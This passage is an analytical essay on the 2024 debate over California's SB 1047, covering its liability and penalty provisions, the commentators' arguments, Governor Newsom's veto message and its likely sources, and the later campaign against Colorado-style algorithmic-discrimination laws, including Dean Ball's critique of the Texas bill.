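The drafters also added the $10 million figure to the definition of a derivative, which seems to have been a mistake. Read literally, the definition covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. That could have freed the original developer from its duties over cheaply fine-tuned copies, the ones that worried the bill's supporters. Mowshowitz instead read the amendment as making the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning below $10 million. A court would probably have agreed with him about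 what the legislature meant.

The amendments did not satisfy several opponents. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the legislature for adding flexibility and clarity, but told the Assembly's speaker that the bill still had "substantial problems". Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, called the amendments "window dressing", according to SC Magazine. Another critic quoted there asked who would evaluate reasonable care and whether it would be a government board. Under the bill, outside auditors would have reviewed compliance every year, but only a court could have ruled on it.

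### What the penalties came to

The final text capped the civil penalty for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, calculated at average market prices. The cap for later violations was 30 per cent. A developer that had used $100 million of computing therefore faced at most $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. In the June version, the percentages applied to all development costs except labour, so they would also have covered data and other expenses.

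These sums are small compared with the harms the bill was about. A $10 million penalty is 2 per cent of $500 million. In the invented example above, a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty costs the developer $100,000 on average, so a company that cared only about the penalty would not buy a $2 million safeguard. The prospect of damages would change that decision, since the attorney general could also sue for damages, including punitive damages, and the bill left victims free to bring their own cases. Most of the bill's deterrent effect therefore depended on how courts would apply negligence law to AI developers, which Ball and the bill's supporters went on to debate.

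### Whether reasonable care amounted to strict liability

Ball had found Anthropic's July letter sensible. He read it as making a developer's liability after a catastrophe depend entirely or largely on the quality of its safety plan. In the amended bill, the plan was only one factor a court could consider. He wrote in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the result might be "in essence, strict liability" for frontier developers, especially those who published their model weights.

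Parts of the letter support his reading. Under its outline of the proposal, a developer is liable when its protocol falls short of best practice and the shortfall contributes to a catastrophe. But under its list of specific changes, the protocol's quality would only be "a factor" in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, and the legislature adopted that change almost word for word. Under the final text, courts were to consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, all of which were "relevant but not conclusive".

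Ball was right that this clause gave developers no safe harbour, since a company could write the best protocol in the industry and still lose in court. But the same is true in ordinary negligence cases, where following industry custom helps a defendant without settling the matter. The clause still let developers defend themselves by showing that they had been careful, which they could not do under strict liability.

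Ball could have made a stronger argument from a clause he did not mention. Apart from the duties of care, the bill prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition did not refer to care, and the list of factors did not apply to it, so a developer that tested a model carefully but wrongly concluded it was safe might have violated it. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defined an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable. A court would probably have asked what such a person could have known at the time of release, which is in effect a negligence standard, but the clause did not state that test.

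For open weights, Ball's fear has some merit even under a pure negligence standard. If no available safeguard survives fine-tuning, a court might decide after a disaster that publishing the weights was itself careless. The developer would then be liable however hard it had worked on the safeguards. It would still have a defence if nobody could have foreseen the danger, or if the attacker could have done the same damage without the model. The *Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to consider the second defence often.

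Mowshowitz replied to such worries by saying that everyone already has to take reasonable care, so the bill asked for nothing new. Calvin made a similar argument in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, a podcast debate with Ball in late August. He said Meta would not be strictly liable for what people did with its models, but would have to show that it had acted reasonably, as it already had to under the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case.

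Ball answered that this described negligence law in general, not how courts had treated software. Cyberattacks that exploit flawed software cause billions of dollars of damage a year, he said, and the companies that wrote the software hardly ever pay for it. Many licences waive liability, and negligence suits mostly fail. He thought this leniency was one reason the software industry had done so well. Without SB 1047, judges might have treated AI the same way, but Ball said the bill would make a duty of care certain.

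Calvin agreed that few such suits had succeeded, but he didn't think waivers were the reason. A waiver binds only the people who accept the licence, so it wouldn't block a suit from a hacked bank that had never accepted one. He argued that the real obstacles were proving what was reasonable, what the company could have foreseen and what had caused the loss, and that these can become easier to overcome after a large enough disaster. He pointed out that before the opioid lawsuits against Purdue Pharma, it had also looked hard to hold a drug company responsible on that scale for the misuse of its products.

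Ball had the stronger argument about duty in this exchange. Courts had not settled whether a software company owes a duty of care to strangers injured by its users' crimes, and they often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, which a cyberattack can easily cause. The bill would have settled much of that question for covered models. Its supporters partly conceded this. Anthropic described the bill as "strengthening and clarifying" the existing law, and Mowshowitz listed several differences, including the attorney general's power to sue and an explicit duty to consider derivatives. The bill still would not have imposed strict liability, since the state would have had to prove a breach.

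Ball also worried about the first case. Investigators might know that a hacker had used a particular model but not have the hacker's conversations with it. An ambitious prosecutor would sue anyway, and a single judge would decide what counted as proof that the model had "materially enabled" the attack, in effect setting a national rule. Calvin responded that tort law has always worked this way, which is true but would do little to reassure the first company sued.

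Law professors also disagreed about the bill. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, whom Mowshowitz cited, pointed out that tort law exists to deter carelessness. He argued that writing a duty down can be useful even if the underlying rule stays the same, because executives are more likely to notice a statute than a line of old cases.

Mark Lemley of Stanford was more doubtful. He said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that people had overstated the risk of rogue AI and that he was "just not sure the benefits are worth the costs". His account of the bill was less reliable. He said it made companies evaluate "all AI projects", but it covered only models above its thresholds. He also said open-source developers would struggle to keep an off switch working on modified copies, but the final text required one only for copies they controlled.

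### Ball's other objections and the final text

Ball wrote that the Frontier Model Division "still exists in all but name", with most of its important functions now handled by the Board of Frontier Models. The board dated from June, when the privacy committee put it in charge of the Division. The final text gave the Division's work to the Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by the board, which grew from five members to nine.

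The agency took over the power to update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and make rules for audits. The Division's other tasks disappeared, including reviewing developers' certificates, charging them fees, accrediting auditors and drafting model jury instructions. But the audit rules were now binding, and the guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties. Developers only had to consider the guidance, but a court might well have held it against a company that ignored it. So Ball's description is fair for the powers that worried him most, but exaggerated for the office as a whole.

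He was less severe in the podcast debate, saying that the Division was gone and that his worries about political pressure on the regulator were "significantly lower". He still thought the agency was the wrong choice because it mainly provides the state government with services such as personnel and computing. He also imagined an audit rule that would require developers to show how customers used their models, which no publisher of open weights could do. The bill limited audit rules to matters such as the integrity and effectiveness of audits, so such a rule could have been challenged.

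Ball's claim that developers could violate federal law by handing over classified information is half right. Some tests for dangerous capabilities draw on government secrets about weapons. Developers could leave such material out of the protocol they published, but they had to give the attorney general an unredacted copy on request, and that clause made no exception for secrets. However, Ball overlooked two other clauses. Under one, the act did not apply where federal law preempted it, and the other lifted its safety duties where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract. A developer could have relied on these to withhold classified material. The drafters could have avoided the problem by adding an exception to the disclosure clause.

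Mowshowitz was also wrong about disclosure. He described SB 1047 as at heart a transparency bill and wrote that developers would have to publish the results of their safety tests. The final text required them to record and keep the results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. They had to publish only redacted versions of the protocol and the audit report. The developer's own risk assessment went to the attorney general.

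Ball wrote that a critical harm "includes 'providing precise instructions' for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure", and argued that users could trick nearly any model into doing that. He left out the scale of damage that the attack also had to cause, the same mistake he had made in February with his wastewater plant example.

Ball's last objection was that the bill was "silent" about trade-offs, since a technique that makes a model harder to misuse may also make it less capable. In the podcast debate, he gave the example of a method that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues were developing to make a model's safeguards hard to remove by fine-tuning. Ball was enthusiastic about the method but said it seemed to make models "a little bit dumber".

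The bill did not mention performance, but it did not need to, because reasonable care already takes costs into account, as Mowshowitz had written in his August guide. Lost performance is one of those costs. If the safeguard in the invented example also made the model so much worse that customers lost $20 million of value, its total cost would be $22 million against $3 million of prevented harm, and a reasonable developer could leave it out. But nobody can measure these quantities well before a release, and a jury would be estimating them after a catastrophe, when the risk would look much more obvious than it had before the release.

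## September 2024, which arguments Newsom's veto message adopted

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on Sunday 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out large models, ignored how people would use them and lacked an empirical basis. Opponents had made most of these arguments over the summer, in one case in the same words. But Newsom left out the objections that had filled the newsletters since February, and he rejected two claims that many opponents relied on.

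### Cost, computation and "actual risks"

Newsom wrote that the key question was whether to regulate models by their cost and the computing used to develop them or by "the system's actual risks", and he clearly preferred the second.

Complaints about the threshold were common by then. In March, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter Normal Tech, then called AI Snake Oil. They wrote that policymakers had no meaningful basis for choosing a computing threshold and seemed to have settled on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily". In July, Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in a paper on compute thresholds that training compute was a poor guide to risk, partly because smaller models kept overtaking larger ones. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, also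 called the threshold "arbitrary". She wrote that it covered models that used a certain amount of computing *or* cost $100 million, but the bill required both.

Two weeks before the veto, OpenAI released its o1 models, a better example than any of these critics had. As Ball explained on the Lawfare podcast *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), the models use extra computing while they answer a question. They may spend up to two minutes writing thousands of words of working that the user never sees. The bill counted only the computing used in training, so Ball thought the models would probably have escaped it, although they had the best benchmark scores on the market.

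The o1 models show that training compute is an imperfect measure of ability, but a model that excels at mathematics tests may not be able to help someone cause a catastrophe. Newsom cited neither o1 nor any other evidence. He also wrote that "adaptability is critical" without mentioning that the bill let a state agency update its computing threshold. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight groups, including the R Street Institute, had objected that the agency could redefine a covered model with little guidance. The agency could not have changed the $100 million floor, though, so a model below it would have stayed outside the bill however dangerous it was.

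### Smaller models and the "false sense of security"

Newsom next argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous, or more so. Supporters of the bill found this hard to believe, because its opponents had spent months demanding that it leave small developers alone, and Wiener had added the $100 million floor in response. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that there was "zero" constituency for rejecting the bill because it did too little about small models.

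That was a slight exaggeration. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, and her colleague Anna Eshoo had written to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August and copied Newsom. They warned that if only a few major firms had to comply, those firms could bend the rules in their own favour, and they wanted legislators to find ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. Although they were worried about competition rather than dangerous small models, they were asking for wider coverage.

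After the veto, Mowshowitz also quoted a researcher, Ashwinee Panda, who called Newsom's point prescient on technical grounds, because developers were learning to distil the abilities of large models into small ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. California could have amended its bill to do something similar.

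None of this explains why a gap in the bill's coverage justified a veto. A law that misses some dangerous models is worse than no law only if it makes people careless about those models, and that carelessness does more harm than the law prevents. Newsom gave no reason to expect this. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the previous 30 days, by his office's count, most on single problems such as sexual deepfakes or health insurers' use of algorithms. He did not worry that these bills would make the public complacent about everything else.

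### The setting of deployment

Newsom also complained that SB 1047 took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This was accurate, because the bill's main duties fell on the developer of a covered model regardless of how customers used it.

Newsom was less accurate when he wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict functions at all. A business that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under it.

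Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest argument for judging AI by its setting. They began with phishing. As in Chau's later example, the email is harmless and the model never sees the malicious part, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write any emails at all. They made a similar argument about biological weapons. Information about pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most of what a terrorist would ask concerns general biology, so the only way to ensure a model never helped would be to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse, such as email scanners, belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output.

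They allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, and admitted that such defences place a great burden on the rest of society. Ng had used the same idea in May when he compared AI models to electric motors. NetChoice's coalition put it more bluntly, writing that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

Cullen O'Keefe, an AI policy lawyer, answered the essay in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He thought some precautions made sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind were unhelpful. Alexander, like the bill's sponsors before him, objected that terrorists would ignore rules for deployers.

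Someone could agree with nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and still have signed SB 1047. Their argument works well against a demand that models be impossible to misuse, but the bill's standard was reasonable care. They also wanted outside experts to probe new models for early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, which is close to the testing and auditing that the bill required.

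Newsom may never have read Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. His veto message used the terms "high-risk", "critical decision-making" and "sensitive data", which are much closer to the language of algorithmic-discrimination bills and are not Narayanan and Kapoor's. The law firm Covington & Burling noted that the message echoed the risk-based approach of Colorado's new law. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, connected the veto with the essay. He told the bill's opponents that the slogan "safety isn't a model property" would get them a law covering all models, big and small. His remark shows that informed readers saw a resemblance, but it is not evidence of where Newsom got the idea.

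### "Empirical trajectory analysis" and Lofgren's letter

Newsom refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The phrase was not a familiar one in the debate. It reappeared the same day in California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), as a task for Li and two other experts, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Newsom was therefore faulting the bill for lacking a study that he was only just commissioning. (A year later he signed SB 53, which drew on the group's report, according to the California Governor's Office (2025).)

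The phrase reflected a more familiar complaint, that the legislature was acting ahead of the evidence. Lofgren had pressed this complaint hardest. In a 7 August letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy", that nobody yet had standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". She also said she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety".

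Newsom used those eight words verbatim when he wrote that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing guidance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Ng then quoted the phrase approvingly in his newsletter letter *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, attributing it to Newsom. Nothing in Li's article or in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay matches the veto message as closely.

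The shared wording is unlikely to be a coincidence. Lofgren and seven other California members of Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August, saying that methods for understanding AI were in their infancy and that the bill neglected immediate problems such as deepfakes, the San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported. By 17 September he was publicly weighing which risks were "demonstrable" and which "hypothetical", a contrast Lofgren had drawn in August. Her argument had very probably reached his office, though it could have come through a lobbyist who had spoken to both of them. The shared wording doesn't show whether she persuaded him, since an aide might have borrowed it to explain a decision already made.

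Lofgren's letter cites an academic paper on open models by Kapoor and colleagues to support her statement that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. It does not cite Kapoor's newsletter, AI Snake Oil, so the link to newsletter writing is thin. Two trade associations, CTA (2024) and the Software & Information Industry Association, cited a newsletter more directly in their letter of 30 August to the governor's office. They linked to a Substack post and quoted its description of the bill as "an industry-wide consent order", attributing it to an unnamed "commentator", but Newsom did not use the phrase.

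The other resemblances are too weak to trace to a source. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful". Newsom also called it "well-intentioned", but so did the trade associations, and Li called it "well-meaning". Opponents of a bill often describe it this way. Ball argued on the Lawfare podcast that lawmakers should change existing law only in response to "demonstrated harm", but he said so after the veto.

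### What Newsom left out, and what he rejected

Three weeks before the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to reject SB 1047 because of its liability risks, its shutdown requirement and its rule that operators of computing clusters check their customers. He mentioned none of these in his veto message, and he did not complain that the bill was vague or would end the publication of open weights.

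| Objection | Who had made it | In Newsom's message |
|---|---|---|
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Li, House Science Committee Democrats, California Chamber of Commerce | Absent |
| Honest mistakes could lead to perjury charges | Ball, Chau, Y Combinator | Absent; the legislature had removed the clause in August |
| The duties were too vague | Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice | Absent |
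| Developers would stop publishing weights | Ball, Li, House Science Committee Democrats | Absent |
| The harms were purely theoretical | NetChoice | Rejected: the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" |
| National-security risks were a matter for Washington | OpenAI, Ball, House Science Committee Democrats | Rejected: a "California-only approach may well be warranted" |

Two days before the veto, Brookings urged Newsom to base his decision on the bill's actual text and listed four misrepresentations of the bill. To his credit, he included none of them in his veto message.

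The omission of open weights from Newsom's veto message is harder to explain. On 17 September he had spoken of "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to Covington & Burling. It is unclear whether that concern influenced his decision.

Newsom was firmest about California's role. OpenAI had argued that a bill about national-security risks such as biological weapons belonged at the federal level, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted in September. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein had made a similar argument in a June article for Lawfare. Newsom explicitly disagreed, adding only that any state law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren praised the veto that day, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), and repeated that the issue was a federal one, without mentioning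 that Newsom had just rejected that view.

### Towards rules for each use

If regulation should depend on where a model is used rather than on its size, the next step is rules for particular uses. Many opponents of SB 1047 had said they wanted such rules. Ball had not, and the day after the veto he warned against them in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*.

Ball thought that rules limited to "high-stakes" uses would soon cover most of the economy, because officials define such terms broadly. In practice, he wrote, "critical infrastructure" includes financial services, casinos and ballparks, although the term suggests only a small part of all infrastructure. His best example was Newsom's 2023 executive order, which required companies bidding for state contracts to report how they used generative AI. Ball compared this with having to list every way a business uses computers, and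 said on the podcast that some bidders might do the work on paper instead.

Ball proposed an alternative he called conduct-based regulation. The state would start from existing law on how people and firms should behave, and add to it where experience exposed a gap. He said some states might need a new statute against malicious deepfakes, for example. Rozenshtein doubted that this differed much from regulating by use. He said lawyers who file briefs written with AI already have a duty to check that the cases exist, and he expected other professions to work out their own rules in the same way. They disagreed mostly about timing, since Ball objected to writing rules for each industry before anyone knew how it would use AI.

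Mowshowitz praised this part of Ball's post and was nearly as worried. He predicted that use-based rules would burden every business that deployed AI and do nothing about the most capable models. He pointed to AB 2013, which Newsom had signed that month, as an early sign. It required developers of generative AI to publish details of their training data and, unlike SB 1047, had no threshold exempting small developers.

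### Why he vetoed it

Alexander and Mowshowitz did not believe the message. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had spent September worrying about the bill's effect on innovation, and then complained that it left small models alone. He argued that a stricter bill would have been more likely to be vetoed. He offered three other explanations: Newsom feared for the industry, the industry's lobbying had worked, or the veto suited his presidential ambitions.

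Alexander favoured the explanation that donors had influenced Newsom's veto. He named Ron Conway, an investor who had helped organise the technology industry against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to the anti-recall campaign. He also suspected that Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, were involved. But Alexander was relying on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, wrote only that Conway "apparently" lobbied against it, and admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway cared.

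Opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some run by people with ties to Newsom, according to the news report *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor. In Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), Garrison Lovely called the veto the result of an industry pressure campaign.

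Newsom had given grounds for such suspicions in an interview that month, when he described SB 1047 as a rare kind of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.

This establishes access and a possible motive, but no published account describes a conversation that changed Newsom's mind. Conway had backed Wiener's campaigns as well as Newsom's. The bill also had famous supporters, including Elon Musk and more than 125 people from the entertainment industry who signed a letter urging Newsom to sign it.

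Newsom had also given his own reason on stage at a Salesforce conference on 17 September. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About Chilling Effect of AI Bill* (2024) quoted him as saying of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." Fear for California's industry is the best-documented explanation for the veto, because he stated it publicly before he had to justify a decision. It also fits the lobbying accounts, since lobbyists were encouraging this fear. It appears in the veto message only in a few phrases about innovation.

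Mowshowitz thought share prices showed the fear was unfounded. After Newsom's remarks on 17 September, the chance of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 per cent on the betting site Polymarket, yet technology shares did not noticeably move, and they didn't move much after the veto either. This is evidence that the bill would not have been a disaster for the industry, but a modest cost would not have been visible in share prices. If the law would have cut the value of the chipmaker Nvidia by 1 per cent, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised the shares by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes.

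Newsom's veto message was more coherent than its critics claimed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, argued that Newsom vetoed the bill because it sorted models by size, not because "it's too weak". A size threshold can be too strict on large models doing harmless work and too lenient on small dangerous ones at the same time. But Newsom never explained how rules based on where a model is used would stop the catastrophes he said he wanted to prevent.

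Ball believed the message's promise to regulate AI further. He found the rest "very confusing", though he told Rozenshtein that Newsom was right about the difficulty of choosing thresholds. He also called the veto wise, but because he thought the bill attempted too much, which was almost the opposite of Newsom's reason. He noted that the bill's customer checks for data centres had hardly been discussed. But he also guessed that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers football game, when few people would notice.

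### The poll

Mowshowitz agreed about the timing and thought the motive was the bill's popularity. Critics had accused the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, of slanting its earlier polls on SB 1047. The institute then worked with Ball on more neutral wording for a new poll of Californians, and varied the order in which people heard the arguments for and against. In the new poll, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. When asked which side they agreed with more, 54 per cent chose the supporters and 28 per cent the opponents. Majorities of Democrats (68 per cent), independents (58) and Republicans (53) backed the bill.

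The new poll found a lead of 37 points, close to the 39-point lead (59 to 20) in the institute's previous poll. Slanted wording therefore had not produced the lead, and other opponents of the bill could not easily dismiss the new answers because an opponent had helped write the questions.

The figures are much weaker evidence of what Californians thought before the interviewer called. Few people had followed the bill, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, and most were probably reacting to a description they had just heard. Ball thought public support could not show whether the bill was good. The percentages also don't measure how many supporters cared enough to hold a veto against Newsom, so we can't judge from them whether he had any reason to time one to a football game so that fewer people would notice.

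## 2024 to 2026, the campaign against Colorado-style discrimination bills

Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored how people used AI. Colorado already had a law that regulated AI according to its use, SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis had signed in May 2024. By early 2025, about a dozen other states were considering similar bills. Writers who had opposed each other over SB 1047 mostly disliked this approach, as did much of American business.

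### How the Colorado act worked

As signed, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition includes impact, it can cover a practice whose unlawful effect nobody intended. For example, if an employer's screening tool passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's pass rate is 60 per cent of the men's. Federal regulators have long treated a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign, but the employer can still defend the tool by showing that it measures something the job requires.

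The act covered an AI system only if it was "high-risk", meaning that it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected someone's access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the cost or terms of these. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome.

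Developers of high-risk systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination arising from a system's intended or contracted uses. They had to give business customers documentation on the system's training data, limitations and testing. If they learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general and their known customers.

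The act also imposed a duty of reasonable care on deployers, the businesses using these systems. They needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as NIST's. They also had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. Each assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and what the business had done about that risk. The business had to keep the assessment on file and give it to the attorney general on request.

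Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so people who suffered discrimination could not sue under it, though they kept their rights under older laws. A business that had met the act's paperwork requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the state could rebut the presumption. A business also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation itself while otherwise following a recognised risk framework.

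### A small firm and a chatbot

A Denver company with 30 employees might receive 200 applications for a job. If the manager pasted the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot, asked it to rank them, and interviewed the top 20, the chatbot would be a high-risk system under the act and the company would be a deployer. This is because hiring was a consequential decision, and the manager would be using the ranking, which is a recommendation, as a basis for it. The act excluded question-answering chatbots with a policy against discriminatory content, but not when they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

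The company would have had to:

- notify all 200 applicants before deciding, with a plain description of the system and its purpose
- give the 180 people it turned down the main reasons, including how the chatbot contributed and what data it processed
- let them correct wrong personal data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible
- use reasonable care to protect applicants from foreseeable discrimination
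- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days

Businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and a public statement on their website, provided they did not train the system on their own data and used it for purposes the developer had disclosed as intended. If the chatbot's developer had not listed hiring among those purposes, the Denver company would have lost the exemption and had to produce all three documents. A specialised recruiting product would have been legally safer for the company, even if it was no fairer.

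### Ball's reading of the Texas bill

Ball directed most of his criticism at Texas. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, released a draft bill on 28 October 2024 after collecting industry input for nearly a year, according to Covington's *Texas Legislature to Consider Sweeping AI Legislation in 2025* (2024). Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *California Hold My Beer* that the draft might accidentally ban GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. It prohibited any system "capable of inferring" a person's emotions without that person's express consent, and nearly every language model can infer emotions. His reading was sound because the clause applied to what a system could do, not just to how people used it.

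Capriglione filed the bill as HB 1709 in December. Ball's next Hyperdimensional post, *Texas Plows Ahead*, is dated 2 January 2025 in the Foundation for American Innovation's partial copy (2025). He acknowledged several improvements in the new version but called it a "Lovecraftian regulatory nightmare". He pointed out that SB 1047 had covered a few giant models, while this bill covered AI of any size.

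He said seven uses of AI in hiring would probably all require an impact assessment: writing the job description, advertising it, screening out bots, filtering applicants, scheduling interviews, extracting information from résumés and setting the salary. HB 1709's definition of a substantial factor, which he had quoted earlier, does not support most of this. A factor had to be both likely to alter the outcome and "weighed more heavily than any other factor". Software that filters out most of the applicants could meet that test, but interview scheduling could not. His list fits Colorado's act better, because under that act an output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing it.

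Ball put the possible fines for the seven uses at $350,000 to $1.4 million. The bill set fines of $50,000 to $100,000 per violation, so one violation for each use would bring at most $700,000 in fines, and reaching $1.4 million would take two violations for each.

He also wrote that developers modify frontier language models "almost monthly", and that companies would therefore be constantly rewriting their documents. Fortune (2025) quoted this within a week. But Capriglione had modelled his bill on the Colorado act, under which a modification counted only if it created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, and a routine update usually would not.

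One reader objected in the comments on Hyperdimensional that several of the seven uses had a history of discrimination, and gave the example of a hiring model trained on Amazon's past decisions. The reader thought these uses should be regulated because they were so common, which Ball had presented as a reason not to regulate them.

### Who agreed with Ball

In February 2025, *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (Ball, 2025) extended the argument to twelve states. Timothy B. Lee of Understanding AI, who hosts a podcast with Ball, recommended the essay to his readers. He called the proposed rules "onerous" and thought the fight over them might be the year's most important in AI policy.

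Mowshowitz had supported SB 1047, but after its veto he warned against use-based rules. He worried mainly about catastrophe, and a law like Colorado's imposed the burdens of regulation without addressing that risk. Ball thought such a law had a small benefit and a large burden. They reached similar conclusions about these bills but still disagreed about whether the state should regulate frontier developers.

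Adam Thierer of R Street objected to the number of bills, telling CIO Dive that they threatened to create "a confusing patchwork" with enormous compliance costs, especially for small technology companies. The same article put the year's total at around 921 AI-related bills. Only a small fraction of those resembled Colorado's.

### What compliance would have cost

Ball based his main cost estimate on a study of the European Union's AI Act by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. He reported that the EU law could add as much as 17 per cent to a company's spending on AI, though typically 5 to 15 per cent, and offered this as a rough guide to the American bills. The think tank had clarified in 2021 that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, at companies that were not already doing any of the required work. The EU act also requires a formal check of high-risk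 systems before sale, which Colorado's did not. For both reasons, the figure is too high for most American companies.

For small ones, however, a percentage of AI spending may be far too low, because the amount of paperwork depended on how many people a company rejected, whatever it paid for the software. Suppose the Denver company pays $20 a month for its chatbot and needs ten minutes to write each of the 180 explanations. That is 30 hours of work, or $1,200 at $40 an hour, while 17 per cent of a year's subscription is about $41.

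In Virginia, Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by technology companies, opposed HB 2094. It wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that, by its own analysis, compliance could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million. *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), a law firm's article in National Law Review, gave an industry estimate of nearly $30 million. One of the figures may have a misplaced digit, and neither is a good basis for judging the bill.

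### Existing law and hidden decisions

Ball argued that discrimination by software was already illegal. He wrote that developers often catch bias in testing, and when they don't, civil-rights and consumer-protection law can deal with it afterwards. The new bills added duties to prevent discrimination before anyone had shown it had happened. He thought companies would write documents to guard against harms that were either rare or already covered by existing law.

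His evidence on how rare they were is weak. He cited a Washington Post survey that found eight false arrests caused by facial recognition, but it included only cases that reporters could find, so the true number may be higher. Colorado's act also did not cover arrests.

Ball's other example weakens his argument. Hospitals had used software that recommended less care for Black patients than for other patients because it had learned from past spending. Ball called the software badly designed but doubted that it justified such broad regulation. But no patient could have discovered the problem from her own treatment, and researchers found it only by comparing the records of thousands of patients.

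Consumer and civil-rights groups made this argument for the bills generally. A rejected applicant may not know that software ranked her, and if she suspects bias she usually can't prove it, because the evidence lies in how the software treated everyone else. In the screening example above, a woman who failed could sue under existing law, but she would have little reason to think she should, because she would see only her own rejection and the difference between 50 and 30 per cent appears only in the employer's data.

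The groups' argument supports some parts of the Colorado act better than others. The applicant would have learned from the notices and explanations that software was involved. The impact assessment would not have helped her directly, since she had no right to see it. It might have led the company to look for bias, or it might have become a formality that a consultant completed once a year.

Ball also objected that the bills relied on disparate impact, the theory that an unintended effect can count as discrimination. He was right that the bills would make little sense without it, because a company doesn't need a risk assessment to know whether it is discriminating on purpose. But he overstated the point when he wrote that someone would "simply need to show" an unequal effect. The Texas draft, like Colorado's act, covered only *unlawful* effects, so an employer could probably still have defended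 a test by showing that it was necessary for the job.

### The working group and the EU AI Act

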